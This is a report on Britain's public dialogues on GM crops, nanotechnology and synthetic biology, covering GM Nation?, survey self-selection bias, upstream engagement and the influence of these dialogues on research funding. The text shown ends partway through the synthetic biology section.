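# What public debates on GM crops, nanotechnology and synthetic biology taught about AI

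## GM Nation? and the case for earlier public debate

From 2003 Britain held a series of public debates on new technologies, first on genetically modified (GM) crops, then on nanotechnology (the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules) and synthetic biology (the design and building of new biological parts and organisms). Companies already had GM crops close to market when the first debate took place, and many who studied it concluded that the debate came too late. The organisers of the later debates tried to hold them "upstream", meaning early in research and development, before major applications or controversy. Both supporters and opponents of early public deliberation on artificial intelligence now draw on this record.

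Most such exercises are public dialogues, in which organisers recruit members of the public to workshops where they discuss a technology with scientists and policymakers. Participants usually advise rather than decide. The GM debate, called GM Nation?, was less structured, and anyone could take part.

### The quarrel over GM crops

A GM crop is a plant whose genes scientists have altered, usually to make it resist a pest or survive a weedkiller. By 2004 farmers in the United States, Canada, Argentina and China were growing such crops, according to UK Parliament's *GM Crops in the UK* (2004), a briefing for MPs. In Britain the first GM products, including a tomato paste and a cheese, went on sale in the mid-1990s with little controversy, according to the Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*. Controversy grew later in the decade, when North American soya arrived with GM and conventional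 beans mixed together and no label to tell shoppers, and scientists publicly disagreed about the safety of GM potatoes. In 1998 the government began farm-scale trials of weedkiller-tolerant crops to see how growing them affected wildlife, and campaigners attacked the plots. These disputes came on top of the crisis over BSE, or "mad cow disease", which Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005), in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*, call a turning point in how British policymakers viewed scientific advice on risk.

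Scientific bodies had long responded to this kind of unease by providing information. *See-through Science* (Wilsdon and Willis, 2004), a pamphlet for the think tank Demos, traces the habit in Britain to a 1985 report for the Royal Society, the national academy of science. The report made promoting public understanding part of every scientist's job. Critics called the underlying assumption the deficit model, the idea that people oppose a technology out of ignorance and that information will end their opposition. By 2000 a House of Lords committee had described a "crisis of trust" and recommended openness and dialogue.

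### How GM Nation? worked

In 2001 the Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission (AEBC), an advisory body whose members held a range of interests in GM farming, recommended an open process for deciding whether farmers should grow the trial crops commercially, together with a wider debate on the place of GM in British agriculture. Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, agreed in 2002 and set up three parallel strands of work. A panel of 26 under the government's Chief Scientific Adviser reviewed the science, the Prime Minister's Strategy Unit studied the costs and benefits, and an independent steering board ran the public debate on a budget of £500,000.

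This account follows Rowe and colleagues, whom the board appointed as unpaid official evaluators. In November 2002 the organisers held nine preliminary workshops of 16 to 20 people, eight of them for members of the public with no active part in the controversy. They wanted to learn how ordinary people made sense of GM, and so which questions the main debate should ask. The main debate ran for six weeks, from 3 June to 18 July 2003. Six professionally run national meetings drew about 1,000 people. Local authorities and other large organisations hosted some 40 more, and voluntary groups held hundreds of their own. The journalist Michael McCarthy reported 675 meetings in all, and the organisers estimated total attendance at about 20,000. Anyone could also fill in a feedback form with 13 attitude questions, on paper or online, and 36,557 forms came back.

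The organisers knew that open meetings attract people with strong views, so as a check they recruited 77 people, a rough cross-section of the population, into ten small "narrow-but-deep" groups. Each group met twice, two weeks apart. Between meetings, members looked into GM on their own and kept diaries of what they found. They completed the feedback form at the start and again at the second meeting.

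### What people said and what ministers decided

The steering board summarised the results in seven messages, which the campaign site GMWatch reproduced in *Most Britons oppose GM crops*. People were generally uneasy about GM, and their attitudes hardened as they engaged with it more. Few supported early commercialisation, and many mistrusted government and multinational companies. People wanted to know more and to see more research done. The board added that developing countries had special interests, and that participants had valued the debate. Of those who returned forms, 54% never wanted to see GM crops grown in the UK.

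The trade site Just Food reported that many participants also thought ministers had already made up their minds. Beckett promised to listen, and on 9 March 2004 she announced her decision to the House of Commons (Hansard, 2004). Britain would oppose commercial growing of the GM beet and oilseed rape tested in the trials. It would agree in principle to the GM maize if farmers managed it as in the trials and the company monitored weedkiller use and provided new evidence when the European licence expired in 2006.

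That split matched the farm trial results for each crop. In beet and spring oilseed rape, the weedkiller had worked so well that the GM fields held fewer weeds, insects and seeds for birds to eat than conventional fields. GM maize fields held more wildlife than conventional ones, though critics objected that many of the conventional fields had been treated with atrazine, a harsh weedkiller that the European Union was about to phase out. When an opposition MP asked what the point of the debate had been, Beckett replied that the AEBC had never intended a referendum, only an exploration of the public's concerns and questions. She also argued that her rules on labelling, monitoring and separating GM from other crops gave people the caution they had asked for.

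The decision on GM maize reveals the most about the debate's influence. The trials and the debate both weighed against GM beet and rape, so the government's refusal of those crops cannot show which one influenced it. On maize, the trials and the debate disagreed, and the government followed the trials. Rowe and colleagues judged the debate's influence to be minor, with later policy showing "no clear input from the debate results". Ministers were also constrained because EU member states approved GM crops collectively.

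Three weeks after the announcement, Bayer CropScience, the only company with authorisation for GM maize in Britain, dropped the crop. According to Times Higher Education's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK* (2004), the company blamed government constraints for making the maize "economically non viable". People who wanted no GM crops therefore got their wish for the time being, but little of this was due to the debate. Public feeling may well have led ministers to attach stricter conditions, but shoppers had already made that feeling plain. The Strategy Unit had found that public attitudes and supermarket policies would limit any economic gain from the crops then available.

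### Who filled in the forms

In the same Commons exchange the opposition spokesman, John Whittingdale, wrongly said the debate had shown that 90% of the public opposed commercial growing. The feedback forms came from people who had chosen to fill them in, so they did not measure the views of the public as a whole. A better measure already existed. Between 19 July and 12 September 2003, just after the debate closed, the polling firm MORI interviewed 1,363 people in their homes for the University of East Anglia, using quotas to match the British population and repeating the attitude questions from the feedback form. *GM Food*, published by MORI's successor, Ipsos, reports that 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it, 39% neither supported nor opposed it, and 11% did not know or did not answer.

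The table compares these figures with those from the open forms. The trade site Fruitnet listed several of the open-form totals. The wording differs between columns, so only the broad pattern is reliable.

| Subject | Open feedback forms (36,557) | Representative survey (1,363) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 93% thought not enough was known about GM foods | 85% thought we do not know enough about long-term effects on health |
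| Benefits | 85% thought GM crops would benefit producers but not consumers | 45% agreed that GM crops could benefit consumers |
| Rejection | 54% never wanted GM crops grown in the UK | 36% opposed GM food |

The large number of forms did not protect the result from bias in who answered. A random sample of 36,557 would have a margin of error of about half a percentage point, against roughly two and a half for a sample of 1,363, but those margins cover only chance variation in sampling. It does not take much bias to produce a gap like this one. If 36% of the whole population would have ticked "never", opponents would have made up 54% of the forms returned if they were only about twice as likely as everyone else to return one.

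The two groups had nearly the same level of doubt about GM food but differed on whether to reject it. *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making* (Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues, 2005), the evaluators' own comparison, describes British opinion as fragmented, with a good deal of ambivalence alongside outright opposition. In the survey, 56% agreed that they had mixed feelings about GM food, and "mixed feelings" probably describes many of the 39% in the middle better than "undecided" does.

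Opponents of GM food still outnumbered supporters nearly three to one in the representative sample, and 79% wanted organisations separate from government to regulate it. Nick Pidgeon, who directed the evaluation, told FoodNavigator (*British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report*, 2004) that the survey broadly mirrored several of the steering board's conclusions, but that outright opposition was probably lower than the debate had suggested.

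The survey is also a poor guide to what people would think after discussing the subject, since only 19% of respondents felt well informed about it. The nearest thing to evidence on that comes from the narrow-but-deep groups, whose members began with no fixed position, according to the Open University account. Over two weeks they grew more convinced of some benefits, mainly medical ones, but also more worried about the risks. They ended up wanting a delay, whereas just over half of the open respondents wanted a permanent ban. This fits poorly with the deficit model, because learning more made people more concerned, though the groups had only 77 members and lasted only two weeks. Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend, in a letter to *Nature*, disputed the board's use of these groups to show that the open participants represented the country's views.

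### Why the exercise was hard to judge

The evaluators had other complaints besides self-selection. The steering board wrote down its objectives after the evaluators prompted it, and they received the list only after the first workshop. Nobody could measure some of the objectives, such as running an "innovative" debate. Participants in the national meetings complained that nearly everyone there opposed GM, which left them no one to argue with. The organisers never learned of many of the local meetings, so the final report could not include what people said there. The board had to deliver that report ten weeks after the debate ended, and the evaluators called its analysis "over-hasty, under-resourced and methodologically worrying".

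The timing did not help, because the farm-trial results came out in October 2003, three months after the public debate ended. The MP Andrew George called for a rerun in Green Liberal Democrats' *GM public debate was a fig leaf* (2003). A Commons committee thought the debate worthwhile but "an opportunity missed". *On evaluating the GM Nation?* (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006) attributes some of the failings to time, money and political pressure, and others to a lack of people who knew how to design a debate of this kind. Still, those who attended the national meetings enjoyed them and generally found them fair and competently run.

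Rowe and colleagues judged the debate's success by the sponsors' stated aims, the participants' own remarks and nine criteria from the academic literature, including representativeness, early involvement and influence on policy. They left out cost effectiveness because they could not say clearly what it would mean here. Influence was the hardest criterion to assess, since an effect on policy may take years to appear and many other causes will have been at work by then. They therefore concentrated on the process, reasoning that a well-run debate is more likely to have good results than a badly run one. That is sensible, but even a well-run debate can fail to change anything.

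Despite the flaws of GM Nation?, most respondents in the same MORI survey thought debates like it would be useful for other new developments in science and technology. 34% thought they would be very useful and 43% fairly useful (Pidgeon 2004, *Perceptions and Public Policy*).

### The argument for starting earlier

Wilsdon and Willis thought the biggest flaw in GM Nation? was its timing. By 2003 companies had spent years and a lot of money on particular crops, and regulators were asking only whether those crops were safe. Members of the public also wanted to know why this technology had been chosen over others, who owned it, who would benefit, and who would answer for any surprises. A debate about finished products left them little to do but accept or reject them. Wilsdon and Willis wanted people to raise these questions while the answers could still affect what scientists worked on. They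 proposed starting with nanotechnology, which they thought was at roughly the stage biotechnology had reached around 1980. In the summer of 2004, the Royal Society's report on nanotechnology and the government's ten-year science strategy adopted the same language about early public debate.

GM Nation? came too late to affect which GM crops were developed. But it was early enough to influence the licensing decision, which ministers announced eight months later, so lateness cannot explain why it barely affected that decision.

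*See-through Science* includes an example that complicates the case for early debate. In 1994, years before the British quarrel over GM food, the Science Museum and the BBSRC, the public funding body for bioscience research, held a three-day conference on plant biotechnology at which a panel of ordinary citizens questioned experts and drew up conclusions. The panel had no way to reach decision-makers, and one commentator quoted in the pamphlet placed the whole initiative "in a political cul-de-sac". The pamphlet's more successful example is human embryology, where public deliberation began early, with the Warnock Committee in the 1980s, and kept pace with the science. Unlike the 1994 conference, that deliberation also had real influence, leading to a standing regulator with legal powers.

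Wilsdon and Willis separate three motives for holding public debates, which people on both sides of the later arguments often blur. The democratic motive, which they call "normative", is that people are entitled to a say in technologies that will shape their lives, whatever the effect on acceptance. The instrumental motive is to build trust or head off a backlash by engaging the public early. The substantive motive is to make better decisions about research by drawing on public knowledge and values. They judged that the government had held GM Nation? partly out of democratic principle and definitely for instrumental reasons. They saw no sign of a substantive aim, because nobody had ever said how ministers would use the results.

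Each case depends on different evidence. If people like a technology less as they hear more about it, as was partly true of the narrow-but-deep groups, that undermines the instrumental case but not the democratic one. The government's ten-year strategy relied on the instrumental case, expressing concern about technologies being "held back by public scepticism" after poor engagement. Wilsdon and Willis rest their argument mainly on the substantive case, which is the hardest to establish. It requires evidence that a funder or laboratory made a different and better choice because of what the public said.

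### Tait's objection

Joyce Tait, a social scientist at the Innogen research centre, thought the whole inference was mistaken. She argued this in *EMBO Reports* in 2009 and again in Tait (2010), in *The governance of science*. She wrote that approved GM crops had done no demonstrable direct damage to health or the environment and that some farmers wanted them, yet many European governments kept them out. She warned that upstream engagement could extend that pattern from products to research. Decisions about science would lose any solid basis in evidence and instead shift with public opinion, which follows the latest events and the media campaigns around them. She would still let the public take part, but under "rules for engagement" that set standards for the evidence people bring to a discussion and oblige them to hear other views.

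The polls partly support her argument. When MORI asked people whether they supported or opposed GM food, 56% were opposed in February 2003, 46% in June and 36% in the survey that followed the debate. Support hardly changed; people moved from opposing GM food to neither supporting nor opposing it. A research programme that takes ten years to produce results cannot keep adjusting to opinion that shifts by 20 points in about six months. However, some of that fall may have occurred because the question appeared in different questionnaires. The University of East Anglia's surveys asked in both 2002 and 2003 whether GM food was a good or a bad thing, and the share answering "bad" fell only from 44% to 40%.

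The reply to Tait is that she mistakes the purpose of public debate, which is to raise questions that experts have not asked, such as who will control the seed, rather than to forecast opinion. Such a question is equally useful whether 36% or 56% of people oppose GM food. Stirling (2012) argues in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* that engagement makes the choice among technologies more rigorous as well as more democratic. The earlier *Response to Derek Burke and others from Andy Stirling and Sue Mayer* argued that farming could develop along many paths, and that whoever chooses the questions and comparisons has a large influence on which path is taken. Davies and Wolf-Phillips (2006) add in *Scientific Citizenship and good governance* that the line between science and its commercial uses has blurred, so basic research already involves interests that outsiders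 may fairly examine.

That answers the charge of chasing polls, but it is less certain that concerns are steadier than attitudes. The share of people who agreed that GM food has unknown consequences was 76% in 2002 and 74% in 2003, but the share who wanted regulators separate from government rose from 59% to 79% (the 2002 figures come from only 296 people). A funder who has heard the right questions also still has to answer them, and there is no agreed way to weigh the values expressed in a workshop against scientific evidence, or against the wishes of the farmer who would have liked to plant the maize. Tait had asked when one group's values may limit another's freedom of choice, and her critics' reply doesn't answer that question. In a case study of European regulation, *Risk Governance of Genetically Modified Crops in Europe*, Tait (2018) observes that there is still very little agreement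 on what went wrong with GM crops, or where and why, and starting debate earlier is the right lesson only if lateness was the main problem.

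## Nanotechnology as the first test of early public debate

Nanotechnology interests scientists and engineers because familiar substances can take on new chemical or electrical properties at very small scales. In 2003 the Prince of Wales's comments on the subject were widely publicised, campaigners called for a moratorium, and officials feared that the field would meet the same public opposition as GM food.

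### The 2004 inquiry

The government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to report on the safety, environmental, ethical and social questions that nanotechnologies might raise. The working group of 15 was unusual for either academy because it included, alongside scientists and engineers, the philosopher Onora O'Neill, Deirdre Hutton of the National Consumer Council, the environmentalist Jonathon Porritt, and Nick Pidgeon, who had directed the evaluation of the GM Nation? public debate. The group collected evidence for a year, and its report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, came out on 29 July 2004.

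The academies also commissioned a representative survey and two workshops to consult the public. The survey measured how many people had heard of nanotechnology. In the workshops, participants heard about possible future uses and questioned a scientist. Few people knew much about the subject. Survey respondents who could say what nanotechnology was were fairly positive about it. Workshop participants liked the possible benefits but worried about long-term risks and who would be in control. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon (2007), in *Moving engagement “upstream”*, see good reason to give the workshops more weight, because participants had discussed the subject. However, the survey's favourable answers came from an informed minority, so the difference between the survey and workshop results does not show that discussion made anyone warier.

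The report made 21 recommendations. Its main safety concern was manufactured nanoparticles and nanotubes (microscopic cylinders, often of carbon) that are "free", or not fixed inside another material. A substance can behave differently as nanoparticles, so safety tests on larger particles of it may not apply. The academies wanted a dedicated centre to research the hazards, at £5–6 million a year for ten years. In the meantime, they said, factories and laboratories should treat the particles as hazardous, manufacturers should list them among a product's ingredients, and nobody should use them to clean up polluted land or water until research showed that the benefits outweighed the risks. The academies also asked the government to pay for public dialogue early enough to inform key decisions.

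### How much was still open

The academies called nanotechnology upstream in three senses. Funders had not yet made many of the big decisions about research money and facilities, the most radical effects were still hypothetical, and the subject had barely reached the British media. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon's working definition of upstream engagement provides a test of this claim, because it requires dialogue to come before both significant applications and social controversy.

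In 2004, nanotechnology met the condition about controversy fairly well, since most people had no opinion about it, but it met the condition about applications only in part. Companies were already selling sunscreens with very fine zinc oxide in Europe, and the European Union's safety committee had asked them for more data by 2003. By 2006, a research centre in Washington had counted more than 300 nanotechnology products on sale worldwide. A debate in 2004 was therefore late for sunscreens but early for the medical and electronic devices that scientists expected over the next 10 to 50 years.

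Whether to pursue nanotechnology at all was no longer an open question in practice. Ministers had asked the academies to identify uses, hazards and gaps in regulation, but not to consider whether public money should go into the field. The remaining choices were which applications to favour and how much to spend on safety. David Santillo of Greenpeace complained in the Responsible Nano Forum's *A beacon or just a landmark* (2009), a collection of reflections on the report five years later, that many of the discussions he had attended started from the view that nanotechnology as a whole was a good thing. That left only the question of how to win the public over.

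Matthew Kearnes and colleagues warned in *From Bio to Nano* (2006) against reading nanotechnology as a repeat of GM. Nanotechnology did come with the same hype as biotechnology in the 1980s and the same narrow debate about risk, as Sue Mayer had pointed out in 2002. But opponents of GM could object to a handful of crops and a shipment of unlabelled soya, whereas nanotechnology included sunscreens, stain-resistant trousers, cancer drugs and computer components, which have little in common except the scale of the engineering. Someone might reasonably welcome the drug and refuse the sunscreen. This variety made a general revolt less likely than the GM comparison suggested, and made "nanotechnology" an awkward subject for a public debate.

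Supporters of early debate also disagreed about its purpose. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon interviewed 24 people between August 2004 and January 2005, including scientists, campaigners, academics and officials. Pidgeon had served on the inquiry's working group, as had two of the interviewees. Several campaigners and social scientists had expected the academies to bury the subject, but changed their minds when they saw who was on the group. Most interviewees supported early dialogue. Some wanted the public to influence what scientists worked on, while others wanted scientists to "get in first", before alarming stories took hold. One nanoscientist said that without public acceptance new technologies "just won't take off".

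These aims conflict, because a public refusal may help a funder choose between lines of research but is a failure for anyone seeking acceptance. One academic feared that officials would tell people they'd already had their say and treat the matter as closed. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon warned of a new version of the deficit model, in which experts who once blamed opposition on too little knowledge would blame it on too little engagement.

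### What ministers did with the advice

In its early 2005 response, the government agreed to promote dialogue, but the document did not include the word "upstream", which the academies had used often. Ministers offered much less on safety. They set up a group of officials to coordinate research but did not create a dedicated centre, and they relied mainly on scientists to propose suitable projects to the research councils. *Britain balks at funding safety research* (Peplow, 2005) reported the Royal Society's disappointment and quoted the physicist Richard Jones: "The government had the chance to nail this, and they haven't taken it."

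The academies repeated the complaint in the Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2006), a review of the first two years. At the academies' request, regulators had checked whether existing rules covered nanoparticles, but concluded that they could not tell without research that hardly anyone had done. The academies welcomed £4 million for methods of measuring the particles. They saw the lack of other research as proof that waiting for scientists to apply for funding does not work for a new problem that crosses several disciplines.

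They were less critical of public dialogue, where they saw some progress. Still, policymakers had helped set the objectives of only a few exercises, organisers needed to analyse the results more rigorously, and the government had no reliable way of taking those results into account.

Anthony Seaton, a lung disease specialist on the working group, did not think the missing safety money was a scandal. He argued in the Responsible Nano Forum collection that a medical funder would rank a theoretical risk from nanoparticles well below pandemics or brain diseases, and that substantial research had begun anyway with almost no new government money. Jones agreed that Britain now had useful research on toxicity, but thought the slow start had harmed the public debate. Safety questions dominated discussion because nobody could answer them, and they crowded out the longer-term consequences that early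 engagement was supposed to explore.

### The first dialogues

*Public Engagement and Nanotechnology*, an essay on Jones's blog Soft Machines, describes the exercises that followed. The first was NanoJury UK, a citizens' jury that met in Halifax in the summer of 2005 to hear evidence and make recommendations. Greenpeace and Cambridge University's Nanoscience Centre sponsored it, the *Guardian* was media partner, and a Newcastle University research centre ran the sessions. Over eight evenings, the jurors heard six witnesses from universities, industry and campaign groups, and considered a wide range of possible uses of nanotechnology.

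The jurors recommended labels on consumer products that contained free manufactured nanoparticles. None of the sponsors had the power to require labels. The academies had made much the same recommendation in 2004. The government had agreed that consumers should be able to make informed choices, but in October 2006 the academies knew of no progress.

The Nanodialogues had closer links to decision-makers. According to the Environment Agency's *A people's inquiry on nanotechnology*, the government's Office of Science and Innovation funded the project in 2005, and Demos led it, running four exercises with different partners. One, with the BBSRC and the EPSRC (the research council for engineering and the physical sciences), dealt with the merging of biotechnology and nanotechnology. Another looked at nanoscience inside a large company, Unilever, and a third involved the development charity Practical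 Action. Participedia, a database of public participation, lists focus groups, stakeholder workshops and deliberative dialogues among the formats.

The exercise with the Environment Agency was a "people's inquiry" into the use of nanoparticles to clean up polluted land and groundwater. Its members made 12 recommendations, including that nobody should use the particles for this purpose until their long-term effects were known. The organisers presented the findings to the agency and to the environment department, Defra, the two bodies best placed to act on them.

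But the academies had given the same advice two years earlier, and the government had said it supported a precautionary approach. The obstacle was legal. A review for Defra had found that regulators could not forbid the release of free nanoparticles without evidence of harm, so the government was relying on companies to hold back. A citizens' panel could confirm that the public shared the academies' caution, but it could not give regulators the legal power or the evidence they lacked.

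In 2005 the Nanotechnology Engagement Group began recording the lessons of experiments in early public engagement, and it studied six British projects. In the group's final report, *Democratic technologies*, Gavelin, Wilson and Doubleday (2007) concluded that early engagement could raise new questions, open funding decisions to scrutiny and prompt scientists to consider the wider effects of their work. Participants could gain knowledge and skills, and scientists could learn that people without scientific training had something to contribute.

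Gavelin and colleagues found it harder to point to effects on policy. They reported that linking public engagement meaningfully to institutional decisions was a challenge, and that the institutions supposed to use it lacked capacity for it and interest in it. They recommended that institutions reply formally to each exercise, saying what they would take forward, what they would not, and why. Such a reply would let outsiders judge whether the public's advice had made any difference, without obliging a funder to follow it.

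The reviewers were close to the work they reviewed. Jones chaired the group, and Robert Doubleday had coordinated Cambridge's part in NanoJury UK. Their admission that the links to policy were weak is therefore more credible than their list of benefits.

Jones writes on Soft Machines that the public's message was consistent across the projects. People were excited about renewable energy and medicine, uneasy about the safety of some nanoparticles, and concerned about who controls and regulates new technology. A funder could agree with all of this and change nothing, because these views do not help it choose between two research proposals. Donald Bruce, an ethics consultant, wrote in the Responsible Nano Forum collection that many early dialogues had been "too general" and should have focused sooner on particular uses.

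### The healthcare dialogue and the funding call

In 2008 the EPSRC held a public dialogue about a decision it was about to make. The research councils were planning a "Grand Challenge", a large programme of goal-directed research, on nanotechnology for medicine and healthcare. The subject was too broad for the money available, so the EPSRC wanted to narrow the call for proposals to one or two areas. It would do this on the advice of about a dozen experts from universities and industry, after consulting researchers, doctors and companies. Its separate advisory panel on social issues urged it to consult the public as well.

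That spring the research firm BMRB ran workshops in London, Sheffield, Glasgow and Swansea. The 88 participants, 22 in each city, were selected for demographic balance, and each group met twice. They read material approved by an expert steering committee and talked with scientists and social scientists. EPSRC staff also attended, which many participants took as a sign that the council was serious.

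The organisers gave participants six possible areas of research, drawn from the consultation with academics, doctors and industry. The table combines Jones's two main accounts: the essay already mentioned and Soft Machines' *Connecting public dialogue with policy in nanomedicine* (2008), which first appeared in *Nature Nanotechnology*.

| Area of research | Public response | In the call? |
|---|---|---|
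| Prevention and early diagnosis of disease | Highest priority | Yes, as diagnostics |
| Better-targeted drugs for serious diseases | Second priority | Yes |
| Surfaces and other means of controlling germs | Lower priority | No |
| Materials to help the body regenerate tissue | Lower priority | No |
| Tools for developing new drugs | Lower priority | No |
| Devices that both diagnose and treat ("theranostics") | Greatest misgivings | No |

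Participants liked technologies that gave them more control over their own health. They could act on an early diagnosis, for instance by changing how they lived, whereas a device that detected a disease and released a drug automatically would take that choice away. They also worried that too much caution could make the field stagnate. They wanted publicly funded science to produce a public benefit, though most did not object in principle to companies taking part.

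It is less clear how far the public's ranking influenced the call. In *Nanotech research funding halted by a thumbs-down from the public*, Corbyn (2008) reported in Times Higher Education that the EPSRC had declined to fund certain areas "based to a large extent on public objections". A week later, in *Hang on a nanosecond!*, Blackwell (2008), the council's senior manager for nanotechnology, replied that the council had not ruled out any area of research. Blackwell said the dialogue had contributed to the priorities of a single call, alongside advice from researchers and research users, and scientists could still apply through the usual route for money to work on any of the other areas. Jones agrees with Blackwell about the headline, but also says the dialogue had a significant impact on the decision.

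The call matched the public's two favourites, diagnosis and drug delivery. But scientists, doctors and companies may have favoured the same two areas, in which case the public strengthened a choice that the experts would have made anyway. Jones does not report how the experts ranked the six areas before they heard from the public, so we cannot tell whether the public influenced the experts or simply agreed with them.

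He also advised the EPSRC on nanotechnology and sat on the dialogue's steering committee, so he was well placed to see what the experts did with the results but had a stake in the dialogue's success. His most specific claim is that the workshops produced useful information that was not obvious beforehand. The reaction to theranostics, which combines diagnosis and treatment, supports this claim, because some scientists saw it as an attractive goal while the participants saw a loss of control.

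Before the workshops began, the council had already chosen nanotechnology, and healthcare as the use for it. Specialists had drawn up the six options, and specialists would make the final recommendation. The dialogue did not change the size of the budget either, as Jones confirmed in the comments under Soft Machines' *What the public think about nanomedicine*. He put the money at about £30 million from the research councils, while Corbyn gave £15 million from the EPSRC, so the two figures may not cover the same thing. Participants could not have moved the money to another kind of medical research, or to the safety centre the academies had wanted, which £30 million would have funded for five or six years.

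These limits also made the dialogue useful. The EPSRC had a decision to make, a deadline and a plan for using the results, none of which GM Nation? had. A participant who said that early diagnosis mattered more than new antimicrobial surfaces was giving advice that a funder could follow the next month. But the limits left the public with no prospect of changing the answers to Wilsdon and Willis's larger questions, such as why this technology and not another.

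The public plausibly changed the EPSRC's choice, at least on theranostics. Wilsdon and Willis's substantive case also requires that the choice was better as a result, and nobody had shown that. Jones himself wrote in 2008 that taking public engagement seriously might lead to significantly better decisions, and called this "the proposition that now needs testing".

The EPSRC also hoped to influence the projects themselves. Blackwell promised to tell applicants and reviewers about the participants' hopes and concerns. A diagnostic test that sends results only to a hospital computer, for example, would fit the wording of the call but not the reason people had put diagnosis first.

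The research councils' wider nanotechnology theme, under which the EPSRC had launched the healthcare call, did not last long. In Soft Machines' *Nanotechnologies and food*, Jones reported that it appeared to have ended and that researchers would have to seek money through open competition or from programmes on subjects such as energy and ageing. The government had meanwhile published a nanotechnology strategy, and Jones found its section on public engagement "particularly unsatisfying".

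## Synthetic biology and whether public dialogue changed research

Synthetic biologists apply engineering methods to living things, for example by redesigning yeast to produce a malaria drug. The work is close enough to genetic modification that funders feared another quarrel like the one over GM crops. In 2009 the BBSRC and the EPSRC commissioned a public dialogue on the whole field. The EPSRC's healthcare workshops a year earlier had informed one funding call, but this dialogue was not tied to a particular decision. That left participants free to question the field itself but made their influence harder to trace.

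### The 2009–2010 dialogue

According to BBSRC and EPSRC's *Summary* of the project, a BBSRC working group began considering the social questions in 2006 and commissioned a report. In May 2008 the report called for better controls. Regulators then met and concluded that the existing GM rules would cover most developments. Plans for a dialogue followed in late 2008, when the councils were already paying for the research. The BBSRC's Collis (2025), in *Celebrating the Year of Engineering Biology at UKRI*, dates public investment in the field from 2007. In 2008 the councils funded networks to bring its researchers together, and there were seven by the time of the dialogue. As with nanotechnology, the public was consulted after funders had decided to pursue the field, but before it had many products.

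TNS-BMRB's *Synthetic Biology Dialogue* describes how the research firm ran the dialogue. The firm first telephoned 41 people with a professional interest, including nine scientists and engineers, seven social scientists and ethicists, and six campaigners, and used their answers to plan the workshops. It then recruited 160 members of the public, 40 each in London, Edinburgh, Newcastle and North Wales, and paid them to attend three sessions. At the first, held in the evening, they discussed science in general and heard what synthetic biology was. They spent one full day on experts' views and on how the research is funded and regulated, and another on possible uses in medicine, fuel, farming and cleaning up pollution. Attendance fell from 152 at the first session to 129 at the last.

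Participants gave synthetic biology conditional support. They hoped it would help with serious diseases, global warming and food shortages. They feared that it was moving faster than anyone could learn its long-term effects, and that large companies would patent the useful results and leave poorer countries dependent on them. They worried more about synthetic products used inside the body than about microbes that make a drug in a factory, and more about microbes released into polluted soil than about those kept in closed industrial tanks. Some of their conditions were specific, such as that biofuel research should concentrate on farm waste and not take land and water away from food.

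Participants were also curious about the scientists, and worried that the pressure to publish would lead researchers to overlook risks. TNS-BMRB drew five questions from the discussions for synthetic biologists to answer. The first three were what the purpose of the work was, why they wanted to do it, and what they stood to gain. Only the last two, what else it might do and how they knew they were right, have much to do with safety.

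Participants wanted the councils to consider the public's hopes and concerns early in funding decisions. For some grants, they wanted members of the public, social scientists and ethicists to help shape proposals. They also asked the councils to judge research on more than its technical merit. Some of the scientists interviewed were anxious about how much say the public should have over funding priorities. The funders interviewed expected engagement to be simpler once the field was more established and its uses more tangible. They were probably right, but by then there would be less for the public to influence.

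Grant and Williams (2010) evaluated the dialogue independently in *Synthetic biology dialogue Interim evaluation report*. They collected questionnaires from 124 of the 130 people they counted at all three sessions. Participants thought the process worthwhile, and the scientists who took part were pleased to find broad support for their research. The evaluators mainly criticised how the dialogue was managed. The group of outsiders overseeing it needed longer to build trust, and its role relative to the councils was unclear. Grant and Williams reserved judgement on the dialogue's influence, because its value would depend on who acted on the findings.

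### Four kinds of influence

A dialogue can influence whether funders support a field, which uses of it they prioritise, what conditions they attach to grants, and how they run their own organisations. The consequences of these changes differ greatly. For example, a council that adds an ethics question to its application form may still fund exactly the same projects.

The councils replied formally to the dialogue, as Gavelin and colleagues had recommended after the nanotechnology exercises. The two chief executives set out what they planned to do in a public letter (BBSRC and EPSRC, 2010). In May 2013 the councils described the dialogue's impacts in *Synthetic Biology Dialogue*. The table compares that account with what participants had wanted.

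| What could change | What participants wanted | What the councils reported in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to fund the field | Progress, with caution | Continued monitoring by the councils' governing bodies |
| Which applications come first | Work on major social problems; biofuels from waste | No change |
| Conditions on grants | Scientists who think through their purposes and the wider effects of their work | BBSRC applicants now consider ethical and social issues when they apply, not later; one joint call, worth up to £2.4 million, asked how they would address such concerns |
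| How the funder works | Early public input into funding | Training that uses the five questions; an EPSRC strategy on responsible innovation; a dialogue on bioenergy |

All the definite changes were to grant conditions and the councils' own procedures. The change to BBSRC applications is the easiest to verify, though the council said it had also drawn on earlier dialogues. This change gives researchers a reason to think about a project's consequences while they can still redesign it.

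In their 2010 letter, the chief executives had also raised a more ambitious idea. They would look into using more public input to shape research programmes, perhaps by convening citizens' panels to discuss a research area before the councils committed money in any particular direction. The councils mentioned no such panels in their 2013 account. The BBSRC had also explored asking members of the public to help set the requirements for grant applicants, but this "was not found to be a practical option at the time", and the council did not explain why. The closest activities to a panel that it reported were the bioenergy dialogue and a dialogue on one of its strategic priorities, and it did not name a funding choice that either had altered.

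### The roadmap and the growth programme

Meanwhile, ministers were deciding how large the field should become. In late 2011 the science minister, David Willetts, asked a group chaired by Lionel Clarke of Shell to write a national roadmap for a world-leading synthetic biology industry. The councils count the roadmap among the dialogue's successes and say the dialogue helped determine the broad make-up of the group and the topics it covered.

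Claire Marris and Jane Calvert, two social scientists who served on the group, give a less flattering account in *Science and Technology Studies in Policy* (2020). They report that Calvert was invited in February 2012, after the group had met four times, because it had no ethical, social or legal expertise. Marris joined as her deputy. No member came from an organisation critical of the field. If the dialogue did influence the membership, it did so late and brought in only people who already worked closely with synthetic biology.

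The two won some changes. They had an early draft's description of a future industry changed from "widely publicly supported" to "of clear public benefit", so that developers would have to show a benefit rather than the public having to give its support. They also persuaded the group to rename the "acceptability" chapter "responsible research and innovation", and wrote about half of it. In that chapter, they used the dialogue as evidence that people cared about the purposes of research and how institutions made decisions.

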